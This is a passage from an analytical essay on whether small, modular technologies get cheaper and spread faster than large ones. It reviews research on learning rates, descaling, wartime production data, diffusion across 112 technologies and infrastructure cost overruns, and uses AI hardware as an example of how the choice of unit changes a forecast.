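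Wilson and colleagues' result for diffusion time has a precedent outside energy. In 1968 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported that new industrial processes spread faster when they needed a smaller investment and when companies expected a higher profit. Wilson and colleagues did not include profitability in their comparison and name it as one of the factors that could be affecting their result.

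### How the advantages reinforce each other

Wilson and colleagues argue that these traits matter most in combination. Short-lived products wear out or become obsolete sooner, which gives buyers more chances to switch to something better. Simple products are easier to redesign. Manufacturers can therefore develop, test and sell new versions more often, which speeds up the cycle of sales, experience and falling costs. Investors then expect the market to grow and invest more, while governments have a stronger case for supporting it. Wilson and colleagues cite the rapid recent growth of solar power as an example.

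This account is plausible, but Wilson and colleagues measured each relationship separately, so their statistics cannot show that short lifetimes cause faster learning or that faster learning causes faster spread. They also note that the effects can work against each other. For example, people may replace their appliances every few years without changing the power grid or buildings that the appliances depend on.

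A small product can spread only as fast as the slowest system it needs. Cars, for example, spread slowly because roads had to change with them. Wilson and colleagues estimate that boilers, engines and consumer products turn over in years, building envelopes and cars in decades, and roads and whole buildings in centuries. Some infrastructure is also modular, such as charging stations for electric cars, which a company can install a few at a time.

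Carbon capture faces a similar constraint. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) points out that even if companies built small machines to capture carbon dioxide, they would still need large pipelines and storage sites to dispose of it.

Government support helped nuclear power and flue gas desulphurization spread despite their rising costs. Wilson and colleagues suggest that large technologies often get such support because their high upfront costs and the serious consequences of failure give governments a reason to share the risk, and because a large project is a visible sign of political commitment. Unit size may therefore predict spread less well where governments make the decisions.

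The comparison also assumes that a small technology can do the same job as a large one. Solar panels and nuclear plants both generate electricity, but Wilson and colleagues know of no small substitute for long-haul flights or for making steel and cement. Even close substitutes can differ in quality. A solar lantern and a grid connection both count as access to electricity, but only the grid connection can run a refrigerator or a workshop.

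Small technologies also depend on standards. A standard design lets factories produce in large volumes and assures buyers of quality. But using many small units has drawbacks. The units have to be coordinated, each purchase takes time and effort, and products that wear out quickly create more waste.

Lumpy technologies can also get much cheaper as their units get larger. Wilson and colleagues cite research finding that larger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Small products can get cheaper when they are made in larger factories, which account for more than a third of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 2001 and 2012.

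### How the finding reached the IPCC

The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, included a graph of learning rates against unit size in its 2022 report on cutting emissions. The graph shows the same 41 technologies with a fitted line. Its caption credits a 2021 paper by Creutzig and colleagues, which used data from Sweerts and colleagues, so the graph adds authority to the original finding but no new evidence.

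Later accounts also stated the finding more definitely. Sweerts and colleagues wrote that smaller technologies "may learn faster" than larger ones. The IPCC's caption states that learning from small technologies "outperforms" learning from large ones and doesn't mention the scatter. *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020), a news item from the researchers' own university, the University of Amsterdam, describes unit size as "inversely proportional" to cost reduction. If that were literally true, making a unit ten times smaller would multiply the learning rate by ten, whereas on the fitted line it adds 1.5 percentage points.

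Wilson has since used granularity to assess government spending. In the 2023 talk, he described a study that rated £72.9 billion of green recovery programmes in France, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom by the average unit cost of the technologies they funded. The study applies the 2020 result to new decisions, so it is not a replication.

### Later work on cost

Almost all the evidence that unit size predicts cost decline still comes from energy technologies. Later studies have done more to refine this evidence than to extend it to other fields.

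Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, separated the effect of learning on electricity generation costs from the effect of larger units and projects. For several technologies, they attributed a substantial part of the past fall in cost to size. In offshore wind, costs rose as companies built more turbines but fell considerably as each turbine got bigger. Builders may still have learned, because projects also moved into deeper water and farther from shore, which raises costs.

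These results complicate any advice to build small units. A technology with a poor record of learning can still get cheaper for years as its units grow, until they approach their maximum practical size. A forecaster who projects a single learning rate would then underestimate the fall in cost while units are growing and overestimate it afterwards. Increasing unit size too fast can also raise costs, because builders lack experience with the new size.

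Hu, Harris and colleagues, in *Technology modularity shapes latecomer cost convergence in renewables*, focus on modularity instead of size, but they compare only solar power and onshore wind. These technologies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that modularity caused a difference in cost. The cost records also cover only 45 countries, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate costs for more than 100 others.

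One reason for the focus on energy is that other industries are harder to study. *A review of methods to analyze technological change in industry* (Toribio-Ramirez, van der Zwaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have seldom applied learning curves to industrial processes such as making materials. Historical data can be scarce, and a single process may combine equipment of many sizes and ages. Production in a mature industry may also take so long to double that no learning is apparent.

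Cost data also exist for other sectors. The collections that Nagy, Lafond and their colleagues used include beer, milk and aluminium as well as energy technologies. Researchers could estimate unit sizes for these products and repeat the test, but they would first have to decide what counts as a unit. For beer, it could be the bottle, the batch or the brewery.

### Spread across 112 technologies

For the speed of spread, there is now a large test outside energy. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, started with 5,990 national records of adoption for 130 technologies, including canals, vaccines, washing machines and podcasting. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each record:

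adoption in year t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

*L* is the final level of adoption, t₀ is the year adoption reaches half that level, and *k* measures how steep the curve is. Growth from 10% to 90% of the final level takes about 4.4/*k* years. Growth from 1% to 50%, the span that Wilson and colleagues used, takes about 5% longer. Greene and colleagues kept 1,750 records from 112 technologies after discarding those that fitted the curve poorly. The median *k* was 0.16, which corresponds to 27.5 years from 10% to 90%.

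Technologies with cheaper units spread faster, but unit price accounted for only 7% of the variation in speed, about a third of the share that Wilson and colleagues found for energy. The share was the same when Greene and colleagues used one median speed per technology, so technologies with records from many countries weren't distorting the result. Their fitted line implies that a technology with the median speed would take about 24 years to spread instead of 27.5 if its units cost a tenth as much.

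The relationship also disappeared for technologies that mainly firms adopt, which make up 61 of the 112. This matters for AI infrastructure because firms and governments buy the chip factories, data centres and power plants. Individuals adopted technologies faster than firms overall, but more slowly once Greene and colleagues held unit price constant. Technologies may therefore spread faster in consumer markets largely because consumers buy cheaper things. The relationship reversed at the top of the price range, where the most expensive technologies spread faster than slightly cheaper ones.

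Greene and colleagues also tested the two traits in Malhotra and Schmidt's grid. Converted into years from 10% to 90%, the median times were:

| Trait | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design complexity | 23 years | 29 years | 37 years |
| Need for customization | 23 years | 23 years | 40 years |

Complexity and customization slowed spread mainly at their highest levels. Complex technologies spread more slowly than simple or design-intensive ones, and customized technologies spread more slowly than standardized or mass-customized ones. Greene and colleagues found no significant evidence that the two traits together slowed spread more than their separate effects would suggest. These results support using the grid to predict how fast technologies spread, but the researchers did not measure learning rates.

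The year a technology first went on sale was a better predictor of how fast it spread than its price was, accounting for 27% of the variation. Newer technologies spread faster, and they also tended to have cheaper units. Greene and colleagues suggest that globalization and trade may have sped up adoption in general. They warn that the older technologies in their data may be more complex and radical, because records of minor inventions from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries are less likely to exist.

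Digital technologies and energy supply had the same median speed, equivalent to about 17 years from 10% to 90%, while transport took about 37 years and infrastructure about 55. The differences between sectors therefore don't follow a simple divide between digital and physical technologies.

Greene and colleagues tested combinations of technology and country traits, and none explained more than 32% of the variation in how fast technologies spread. Their data leave out technologies that never reached the market, so a forecaster can use the results to estimate how fast a successful product might spread, but not whether a new one will succeed.

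## Problems of measurement and cause

Small technologies tend to get cheaper faster than large ones, but this doesn't show that a company could speed up a technology's progress by making its units smaller. Part of the correlation may come from how researchers measure size and learning, and part from other differences between small and large technologies, such as heat pumps and nuclear plants.

### When larger units look like learning

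Suppose the average unit in an industry becomes ten times larger while the number of units also grows tenfold. Total capacity rises a hundredfold, which is 6.6 doublings. If the cost of a unit rises with its size to the power of 0.7, a unit ten times larger costs about five times as much, so the cost per megawatt halves. An analyst who plots that cost against cumulative capacity will find a learning rate of 10%, even though the decline comes entirely from larger units and a unit of any given size costs what it did at the start.

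Counting units instead of megawatts makes the error worse. The number of units has doubled only 3.3 times, so the same halving of cost looks like a learning rate of 19%. The analyst also has to adjust the costs for size, which is the purpose of descaling. Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, applied the method to 16 sets of cost data for energy technologies:

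1. Take from earlier research an estimate of how cost per megawatt changes with unit size.
2. For each year, calculate how much the change in average unit size since the previous year should have changed the cost.
3. Subtract that amount from the actual change in cost.
4. Add up what remains, year by year, to get the costs the industry would have had if its units had stayed the same size.
5. Fit a learning curve to these costs, using the cumulative number of units as the measure of experience.

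In the example above, step 2 accounts for the whole fall in cost, and the descaled learning rate is zero. Healey's results for real technologies include:

| Technology | Final unit size relative to first | Conventional learning rate | After removing savings from size, per doubling of capacity | Descaled learning rate, per doubling of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plants | 32 times | 13% | 5% | 14% |
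| Danish wind turbines | 18 times | 8% | 5% | 11% |
| Liquefied natural gas plants | 13 times | 4% | −5% | −4% |
| Solar modules | 4 times | 23% | 12% | 16% |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | 2 times | 4% | −1% | −2% |
| Heat pumps | Half | 14% | 25% | 21% |
| Median of all 16 | | 6.5% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

For coal, the two corrections almost cancel out. Removing the savings from size cuts the learning rate from 13% to 5%, but counting units instead of capacity raises it again, because capacity doubled seven times while the number of units doubled only three times. Correcting for size raises the learning rate of heat pumps because they shrank, which should have made each kilowatt more expensive.

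Descaling does not remove the advantage of small technologies. Solar modules, complete solar systems and heat pumps have the smallest units in Healey's data, and their descaled rates are the highest after that of geothermal power.

However, the method depends heavily on the estimate of savings from size used in step 1, and published estimates disagree. For American wind turbines, the descaled rate could be from 0.6% to 16%. Across all the technologies, the median is 1.5% if Healey assumes the largest published savings from size and 13% if he assumes the smallest. With the estimates he considers most reliable, it is 6.2%, compared with 9.2% per doubling of units before descaling.

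A statistical model that includes both unit size and experience can't separate their effects on cost when the two rise together closely. Healey tried such a model at a reviewer's suggestion, but in many of the datasets the correlation between unit size and cumulative output was above 0.9.

Descaling may also remove some of the savings that come from learning. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, found that companies usually made units larger only after building many small ones for a long period. In developed countries, the steam turbines in coal plants rarely exceeded 200 megawatts during their first fifty years on the market, then grew to around 1,000 megawatts in the 1950s and 1960s. If engineers needed those decades of practice before they could build large turbines, some of the savings from size are also a result of learning. Pratama and colleagues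 likewise treat experience as a limit on how fast units can grow.

Makers of flue gas desulphurization equipment and natural gas liquefaction plants skipped most of this early stage. They enlarged their units almost immediately, and costs rose. Healey suggests that they were still correcting design flaws while enlarging the units.

The timing of this growth in unit size also affects forecasts. Coal plants had a conventional learning rate of 25% between 1936 and 1973, when their units were growing fastest, but the rate for that period was only 9% after Healey adjusted for the savings from size. Before and after that period, costs rose with experience. A forecaster in 1973 would therefore have found a high learning rate just before it turned negative.

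### Which object counts as the unit

A solar farm consists of panels, and a panel consists of cells. An AI training cluster consists of racks, which are cabinets of computing equipment, and a rack holds many chips. The line that Sweerts and colleagues fitted to 41 energy technologies gives a different learning rate for each of these objects:

| Object | Illustrative size | Learning rate on the fitted line |
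|---|---|---|
| Solar cell | 5 watts | 22% |
| Solar panel | 400 watts | 19% |
| Solar farm | 100 megawatts | 11% |
| AI chip | 1 kilowatt | 19% |
| Rack | 100 kilowatts | 15% |
| Training cluster | 1 gigawatt | 9% |

The line comes from energy technologies, so the figures for AI hardware only illustrate the problem. But a forecaster could double or halve the predicted learning rate of AI hardware by choosing a different unit. The prediction also depends on the year in which unit size is measured. The average new coal unit grew from 14.5 megawatts in 1913 to 467 megawatts in 2000, which changes the learning rate predicted by the same line by more than two percentage points.

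Hindsight can bias the choice of unit, just as it can bias a judgement of how complex a technology is. Sweerts and colleagues limited their discretion by always using a single generating chain, but that rule doesn't determine whether the unit of AI hardware is the chip or the rack. Researchers could choose a rule before looking at the learning rates and then report whether the result holds for other reasonable choices.

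Whether a technology has economies of scale also depends on the choice of unit. Healey collected several estimates by Berry for American wind power. Doubling the size of a turbine had almost no effect on cost, while doubling the size of a wind farm lowered it by about 7%.

A larger unit usually includes additional kinds of costs. The price of a solar panel covers manufacturing, but the price of a solar farm also covers land, wiring and construction workers. These costs may fall at different rates, so it helps to forecast each major component separately, as engineers do for fusion plants. For a training cluster, that would mean forecasting the cost of the chips separately from the cost of the building and its power supply.

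### Whether groups create the slope

Sweerts and colleagues' sample combines demand technologies, such as appliances, with storage and supply technologies. The fitted line predicts a gap in learning rates of about 9 percentage points between a 1-kilowatt appliance and a 1-gigawatt power plant, which differ in size by a factor of a million. The actual gap between the average demand technology and the average supply technology is 10 points. If all appliances had one learning rate and all power plants had another, regardless of size, a line fitted to both groups would still slope down about as steeply as the real one.

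Checking this requires looking within each group. Sweerts and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, and the results made them doubt comparisons across groups. But this test is weak because each group has only 11 to 18 technologies. Judging from the published confidence intervals, learning rates within a group have a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 10 points. That much scatter could easily hide a real effect of 1.5 points for each tenfold change in size.

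The extremes of the supply and storage groups do fit the pattern, with solar panels and lithium-ion batteries at the small, fast-learning end and two hydroelectric technologies at the large, slow-learning end. But these are only four technologies, and they differ in more than size. For example, a dam has to be designed for its site, whereas a battery maker can sell the same cell everywhere.

Adjusting for groups such as appliances and power plants could also hide a real effect of size. If appliances improve quickly because they are small, the difference between the two groups is part of what researchers want to measure. But appliances also differ from power plants in who buys them, how governments regulate them and how many companies compete to make them. Researchers can separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences only by comparing technologies that do similar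 jobs.

### Experience and the passage of time

Some products get cheaper for reasons unrelated to how many have been made, such as better computers, cheaper steel and new materials, which help many industries at once. Lower prices then attract more buyers, so production rises because cost has fallen. A conventional learning curve treats the whole relationship as the effect of production on cost.

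William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, set out this objection in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). In his model, price equals cost and production grows at a steady rate. The exponent that an analyst would estimate from the data is:

apparent exponent = (a + b × d) / (d + a × e)

Here *b* is the true learning exponent, *a* is the yearly fall in cost from outside progress, *d* is how fast demand would grow each year at constant prices, and *e* is the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by 1%.

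A product can appear to have a learning curve even if its makers learn nothing from experience, so that *b* is zero. Suppose outside progress lowers its cost by 3% a year, demand would grow by 5% a year anyway, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%. Sales then grow by about 8% a year, and the apparent exponent is 0.03/0.08, or 0.375. This is equivalent to a learning rate of 23%, the same as the published rate for solar panels.

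The size of the error depends on how fast the market grows. If demand for the same product grew by 37% a year, the apparent learning rate would fall to 5%. Many household appliances are mature products with slow-growing sales, so this error could give them high apparent learning rates even if their makers learned no faster than anyone else. Small technologies would then appear to learn faster partly because their markets are older.

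Adding time to the statistical model seldom solves the problem. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* points out that when production grows exponentially, as it often does, Wright's law and a steady yearly decline in cost can both fit the data. To tell them apart, researchers need a case in which production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost.

### Evidence from wartime production

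During the Second World War, the American armed forces ordered what they needed for battle, not what was getting cheaper, and defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. Orders for many products later fell. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

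Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this episode to separate experience from time. They assembled three sets of data, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs. They then estimated how much costs fell with experience and how much they fell each month regardless. Converted into learning rates, their main results are:

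| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time each account for roughly half of the decline. This is good evidence that making more of something lowers its cost, and that conventional learning rates can be considerably too high. Our World in Data, a website that explains research to the public, describes cumulative experience as the cause of the falling prices and leaves out the role of time.

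The evidence is strongest for labour. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original result. The researchers also had to estimate how much companies had produced before the war, and other plausible assumptions raise the share due to time to as much as 70%.

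Wartime production was also unusual. Factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, whereas solar panels and chips go through many generations. Contracts often paid companies their costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to economize. The study has no monthly data on research spending, so its estimate of the effect of experience may include some of the benefits of research. It also measures only the average effect of experience and doesn't test whether small products benefit more than large ones.

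### Missing failures and other causes

Researchers can measure a learning rate only for a product that people kept buying, because one that fails early produces too little data. Sweerts and colleagues say that a sound learning curve needs data covering several doublings of capacity, and preferably a hundredfold increase.

Missing data on failed products could make small technologies appear to improve faster than they do. When a new gadget stays expensive, its maker stops selling it, and nobody publishes its learning curve. Governments, however, may keep paying for a reactor design that stays expensive, and the cost of each plant goes on the public record. Suppose half of all small technologies have a learning rate of 20% and the other half have a rate of 5%. If only the faster-improving half survives, researchers will report an average of 20% when the true average is 12.5%.

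Selection can also work the other way. Wilson left solar panels and mobile phones out of the 2012 analysis because they were too early in their growth to show the whole pattern. Not every surviving small product improves quickly, either. Our World in Data names bicycles and fridges, along with coal plants, as products that do not follow Wright's law.

Age affects the learning rate even among technologies that survive. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues divided the growth of technologies into an early stage, a period of acceleration and a period of steady growth. In 35 of 49 cases, the learning rate was higher during acceleration than in the early stage. Comparing a large technology that companies have barely begun to build with a small one whose growth is accelerating would therefore exaggerate the effect of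 size.

Unit size can itself be a result of falling costs or changing markets. Most early Swiss heat pumps were too large for homes, which limited their market to office buildings. Between 1983 and 2008 the average unit shrank from about 19 kilowatts to 9, while cost per kilowatt fell by almost half. Smaller units may have opened the housing market, giving manufacturers more experience and so lowering costs, or lower costs may have attracted homeowners, who then wanted smaller units. Engineers also build large units where size saves money and small ones where it doesn't, so large-unit and small-unit technologies differ before any learning begins.

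Several other causes could affect both size and learning:

- **Research spending.** A learning curve based only on production gives experience the credit for savings that came from the laboratory, as Jamasb (2007) and *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* both point out. Adjusting for research is difficult because companies spend more on products they expect to sell. In a study of a chemical company by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, cost followed experience most closely for the products that had their own research projects.
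- **Market growth.** A growing market attracts new factories, suppliers and competitors, all of which can lower prices. This would matter if small products tend to have faster-growing markets.
- **Regulation.** New safety or pollution rules can raise the cost of a large plant while its builders are getting better at building it, as may have happened with nuclear power.
- **Customization.** Large plants usually need more adaptation to their sites, and that may be what slows learning.

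### Who learns from whom

The choice of whose experience to count can change a forecast even when unit size and the learning rate stay the same. *The structure of technological learning*, the April 2026 study, compares alkaline electrolysers, an established technology, with proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which use scarce metals such as platinum and iridium.

The stack is the core of an electrolyser, where electricity splits the water. Alkaline and PEM electrolysers both have modular, mass-produced stacks, and the study gives both a learning rate of 20%. At that rate, the cost of a PEM stack halves from $600 to $300 per kilowatt after about three doublings of experience. If PEM makers learn from every electrolyser, they start with about 24 gigawatts of experience, nearly all of it from alkaline machines, and the doublings require about $60 billion of spending on stacks. If they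 learn only from other PEM machines, they start with about 1 gigawatt, and the doublings require only $3 billion.

The gap widens for a target of $100 per kilowatt:

| Assumption about PEM makers | Capacity needed | Spending on stacks |
|---|---|---|
| They learn from all electrolysers | 6,180 gigawatts | More than $890 billion |
| They learn only from PEM electrolysers | 287 gigawatts | $41 billion |

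Progress is cheaper in the forecast that counts fewer past machines because both forecasts start from today's cost and use the same learning rate, so the one with less past experience reaches each doubling sooner. In practice, a forecaster who changed the measure of experience would also have to re-estimate the learning rate from past data, which may not be possible for a new technology with little history.

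Stacks also account for less than half the cost of an electrolysis plant. The rest is supporting equipment, engineering and construction, for which the study assumes a learning rate of 10%. If American builders learn only from American projects, they would have to build about 54 gigawatts to lower these costs to $1,000 per kilowatt. If they learn from projects everywhere, the world would have to build about 189 gigawatts, but other countries could build most of it. A small, mass-produced core therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole plant will get cheaper quickly, or that one country will benefit from another's experience.

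A careful forecaster would run the calculation under several assumptions and look for evidence of which is most realistic, such as whether competing makers share suppliers, equipment and staff.

### A study that could identify the effect

To find out whether small units cause faster learning, researchers would ideally compare products that do the same job but differ in size for reasons unrelated to their expected cost. For example, a road tunnel might limit the size of turbine that can reach one region but not another, or a subsidy might apply only below a certain capacity. Orders would also have to rise and fall for reasons other than price, as they did during the war.

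Researchers could then estimate:

log(cost per megawatt) = product + year − (1 − s) × log(size) − (b + c × log(size)) × log(units built)

The "product" term accounts for each product's fixed traits, and the "year" term accounts for outside progress that helps all products equally. The term with *s* removes the savings from building larger units. This leaves the effect of experience, and *c* shows whether that effect changes with unit size. If *c* is negative, larger units improve more slowly with experience.

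The researchers would have to choose the unit and the measure of experience before seeing the results. They would also have to follow every product from its launch, including those that failed, and record research spending and changes in regulation. To separate the effects of size and modularity, they would need to study small products that are hard to divide into modules and large ones that are easy to divide, as well as the more usual combinations.

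No such study exists for energy technologies, but researchers could start with the wartime records. These include early and late costs for 523 products of very different prices, and orders for them depended mostly on the war. Researchers could test whether the cheaper products benefited more from experience, but they would have to allow for complexity, since a bomber is both more expensive and harder to redesign than an artillery shell. Engineers could rate each product's complexity without knowing how quickly its cost fell.

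## Cost overruns in modular and custom-built projects

A project's cost overrun is its actual cost divided by the cost that planners estimated when they decided to build, so a ratio of 1.5 means the project cost 50% more than planned. Unlike learning rates, which compare each unit of a technology with earlier units, overruns show how accurately planners predicted a project's cost. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether building a large project from small, repeated units makes its cost easier to predict.

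### Modular natives

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested this claim in June 2026. They coined the term "modular native" for a basic building block that is modular from the start, such as a solar cell, a shipping container or a Lego brick. According to the theory, projects made from such blocks should have smaller and more predictable overruns, because a modular design keeps most of the variation inside the modules.

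Their data cover 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries, worth almost $5 trillion at 2025 prices. After adjusting for inflation, they found these overruns for some of the main types:

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share over budget by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
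| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues class solar power, transmission, wind power and pipelines as modular natives and group the remaining 19 project types as "other". The average cost overrun is 12% for the modular natives and 54% for the rest. Among modular natives, 8.3% of projects exceeded their budgets by more than 50%, compared with 18.7% of the others.

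### Why some averages do not predict

Flyvbjerg and colleagues put most weight on the extreme cases. They fitted a Pareto distribution to the projects that went over budget. In this distribution, the share of projects whose cost ratio exceeds *x* is proportional to:

x^(−α)

The tail parameter α determines how quickly overruns become rarer as they get larger. It is 2.63 for modular natives and 0.97 for other projects. Each doubling of the cost ratio reduces the number of projects that exceed it to about a sixth among modular natives, but only to about half among other projects.

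Suppose α is exactly 1 and 1,000 projects cost at least twice their budget. Then 500 cost at least four times their budget, and 250 at least eight times. Each band (two to four times budget, four to eight, and so on) has half as many projects as the one before, but their costs are twice as large relative to budget, so every band adds about the same amount to the total. The average never settles, because a researcher who keeps collecting projects will eventually find a much larger overrun that pulls it up again. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before. If α is 2.63, each band adds only about a third as much as the one before, so the most extreme overruns have little effect on the average.

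Real projects have finite costs, since owners run out of money or give up. The difference between 0.97 and, say, 1.03 also matters less than it seems, because the average would exist at 1.03 but settle too slowly to be much use. In practice, a value near or below 1 means that the average of past overruns is a poor guide to the next project and probably an underestimate.

A few very large overruns can raise the average for IT projects. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects. But one project in six overran by an average of 200%, so the others must have come in slightly under budget on average. The 2026 average for IT is 73%, from 5,360 projects. A fat-tailed distribution of overruns would produce an average that grows with the sample, though the two samples may also differ in other ways.

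Medians and percentiles are more stable than averages. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, uses data on 180 reactors. The median overrun was 65%, a quarter of the reactors exceeded 179%, and the worst exceeded 1,200%. That one reactor adds almost 7 percentage points to the average but hardly moves the median. Even if a fat-tailed reference class makes the average unreliable, a forecaster can still say how often its projects went over budget by at least half.

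### How strong the comparison is

The weakest part of the study is how it sorts projects. By their own account, Flyvbjerg and colleagues noticed a pattern in the table of 23 project types ranked by average overrun, then classed the four types with the lowest overruns as modular. If they had picked the four without seeing the results, the match between modularity and low overruns would be impressive evidence, because it would occur by chance only once in 8,855 tries.

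They would have preferred to compare each type's modularity with its overruns, but they know of no rigorous, generally accepted way to measure modularity. They combined the other 19 types for the same reason. They considered comparing modular natives with only the most bespoke projects, such as the Olympics, but decided against it because critics could accuse them of cherry-picking.

Classifying solar and wind power as modular is easy to defend, because Flyvbjerg had already done so in an earlier article, summarized by Saïd Business School, that called dams and nuclear plants bespoke. Including pipelines in the modular group but not roads is harder to justify. Both consist of similar lengths laid across varied ground. Their average overruns are 14% and 15%, and 9.6% of pipelines and 10% of roads went over budget by more than 50%. Moving roads into the modular group would still leave a gap,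 with average overruns of 14% for modular projects and 64% for the rest. But any list ranked by overrun will show a gap between the averages of its two parts, wherever it is divided.

Projects of the same type can differ in modularity. Flyvbjerg's earlier list of the best modular projects includes the Madrid Metro, the Empire State Building and a Tesla battery factory, but the 2026 study puts rail and buildings in the "other" group. A stronger test would have engineers rate the modularity of individual projects before seeing what they cost.

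The average for the "other" projects also depends heavily on IT, which makes up 5,360 of the 10,399. Without IT, the group's average overrun falls from 54% to about 33%, which halves the gap with modular natives. The share of projects more than 50% over budget barely changes, at 19%. IT therefore has about the same proportion of large overruns as the rest of the group, but its worst overruns are far larger. IT may also account for much of the group's fat tail. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found part of the IT tail so fat that no average overrun exists, but the 2026 paper gives no tail parameter for the other projects without IT. The IT figures are also a first sign that "digital" may be a poor guide to risk.

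Pipelines account for 437 of the 612 modular projects. Including them narrows the gap between modular and custom-built projects, because without them the average modular overrun drops from 12% to 8%. But only 51 modular projects went over budget by more than half, and 42 of those were pipelines. That leaves nine such cases for solar, wind and transmission combined, far too few to establish the distribution of their extreme overruns.

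When every type counts equally, regardless of its number of projects, overruns average 9% for these four types and 63% for the others. The four types' low overruns are therefore not an artefact of sample sizes, but it remains uncertain whether modularity explains them.

The reported statistics appear to contain an error. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare the two groups' large overruns with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the values and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They report a statistic of 4.55 and a p-value below 0.001, but for two groups that statistic gives a p-value of about 0.03. The simpler comparison of 8.3% with 18.7% would be statistically significant on almost any test if the 11,011 projects were independent, but they are not fully independent because projects of one type share methods and builders. The researchers also classified whole types rather than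 individual projects, so the real comparison is closer to four types against 19.

The reported Mood's median test for the two tail parameters has a statistic of 8.03 and a p-value of 0.0046. These numbers are consistent with each other, but the test compares the medians of two groups, and a difference in medians is not evidence about how fat the tails are.

Missing projects probably bias the figures in the other direction. Organizations that keep good records and share them tend to be better managed, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect projects outside their sample to perform worse. The database also includes only completed projects, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, so a reactor abandoned half-built doesn't count as an overrun, however much its owners spent on it.

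Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that nobody should fully accept the theory based on one study, and they ask other researchers to repeat it with better data. They are less cautious about China, attributing its industrial success largely to modular natives, although only 141 of the projects are Chinese.

### Overruns and the size of power projects

Power projects allow a closer comparison, because they all produce electricity and researchers know their capacity. Using data from 350 such projects, Wilson and colleagues found that cost overruns rise with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants but fall with size for solar and wind.

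The data on the 350 projects draw on earlier research by Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy scholar whose own results differ. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014) examined 401 projects in 57 countries in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*. According to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, the three researchers found that larger projects had worse overruns only among dams. Nuclear plants went over budget regardless of size, and larger thermal plants had smaller overruns than smaller ones, the opposite of what Wilson and colleagues found.

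The evidence on wind is also mixed. Sovacool's *Cost Performance and Risk in the Construction of Offshore and Onshore Wind*, a separate study of 51 wind farms, found no significant relationship between overruns and the size of either the farm or its turbines. It did find signs of higher risk for large farms far offshore that used new turbines and foundations. The evidence that solar and wind projects get less risky as they grow is weaker than the evidence that they don't get riskier.

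The differences between technologies are more consistent than the effect of size within each one. Sovacool and Hanee Ryu published a larger study of 662 energy projects in 2025, and its averages fall in a similar order:

| Technology | Gilbert and colleagues | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | Sovacool and Ryu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 117% | 120% | 103% |
| Hydroelectric | 71% | 75% | 37% |
| Thermal | 13% | 18% | 10% |
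| Wind | 8% | 12% | 5% |
| Solar | 1% | 1% | −2% |

The 2025 figures come from Hurley (writing for Boston University), Power Magazine, and pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). The three columns are not independent. Sovacool led both the 2025 study and the research behind the first column, and Flyvbjerg's team took some of its data from academic studies, so the same projects probably appear in more than one column. The average for dams also halved in the newest study, which shows how much these averages depend on the sample.

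Sovacool and Ryu found that the risk of overruns rose sharply above 1,561 megawatts, but this may reflect the type of technology more than the size of the project. In the 2014 data, the average dam had a capacity of 1,865 megawatts and the average reactor project 987, compared with 35 for wind farms and 39 for solar farms. A threshold that high would mostly separate dams and reactors from everything else, unless the analysis compared projects of the same type.

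### Predictability and learning

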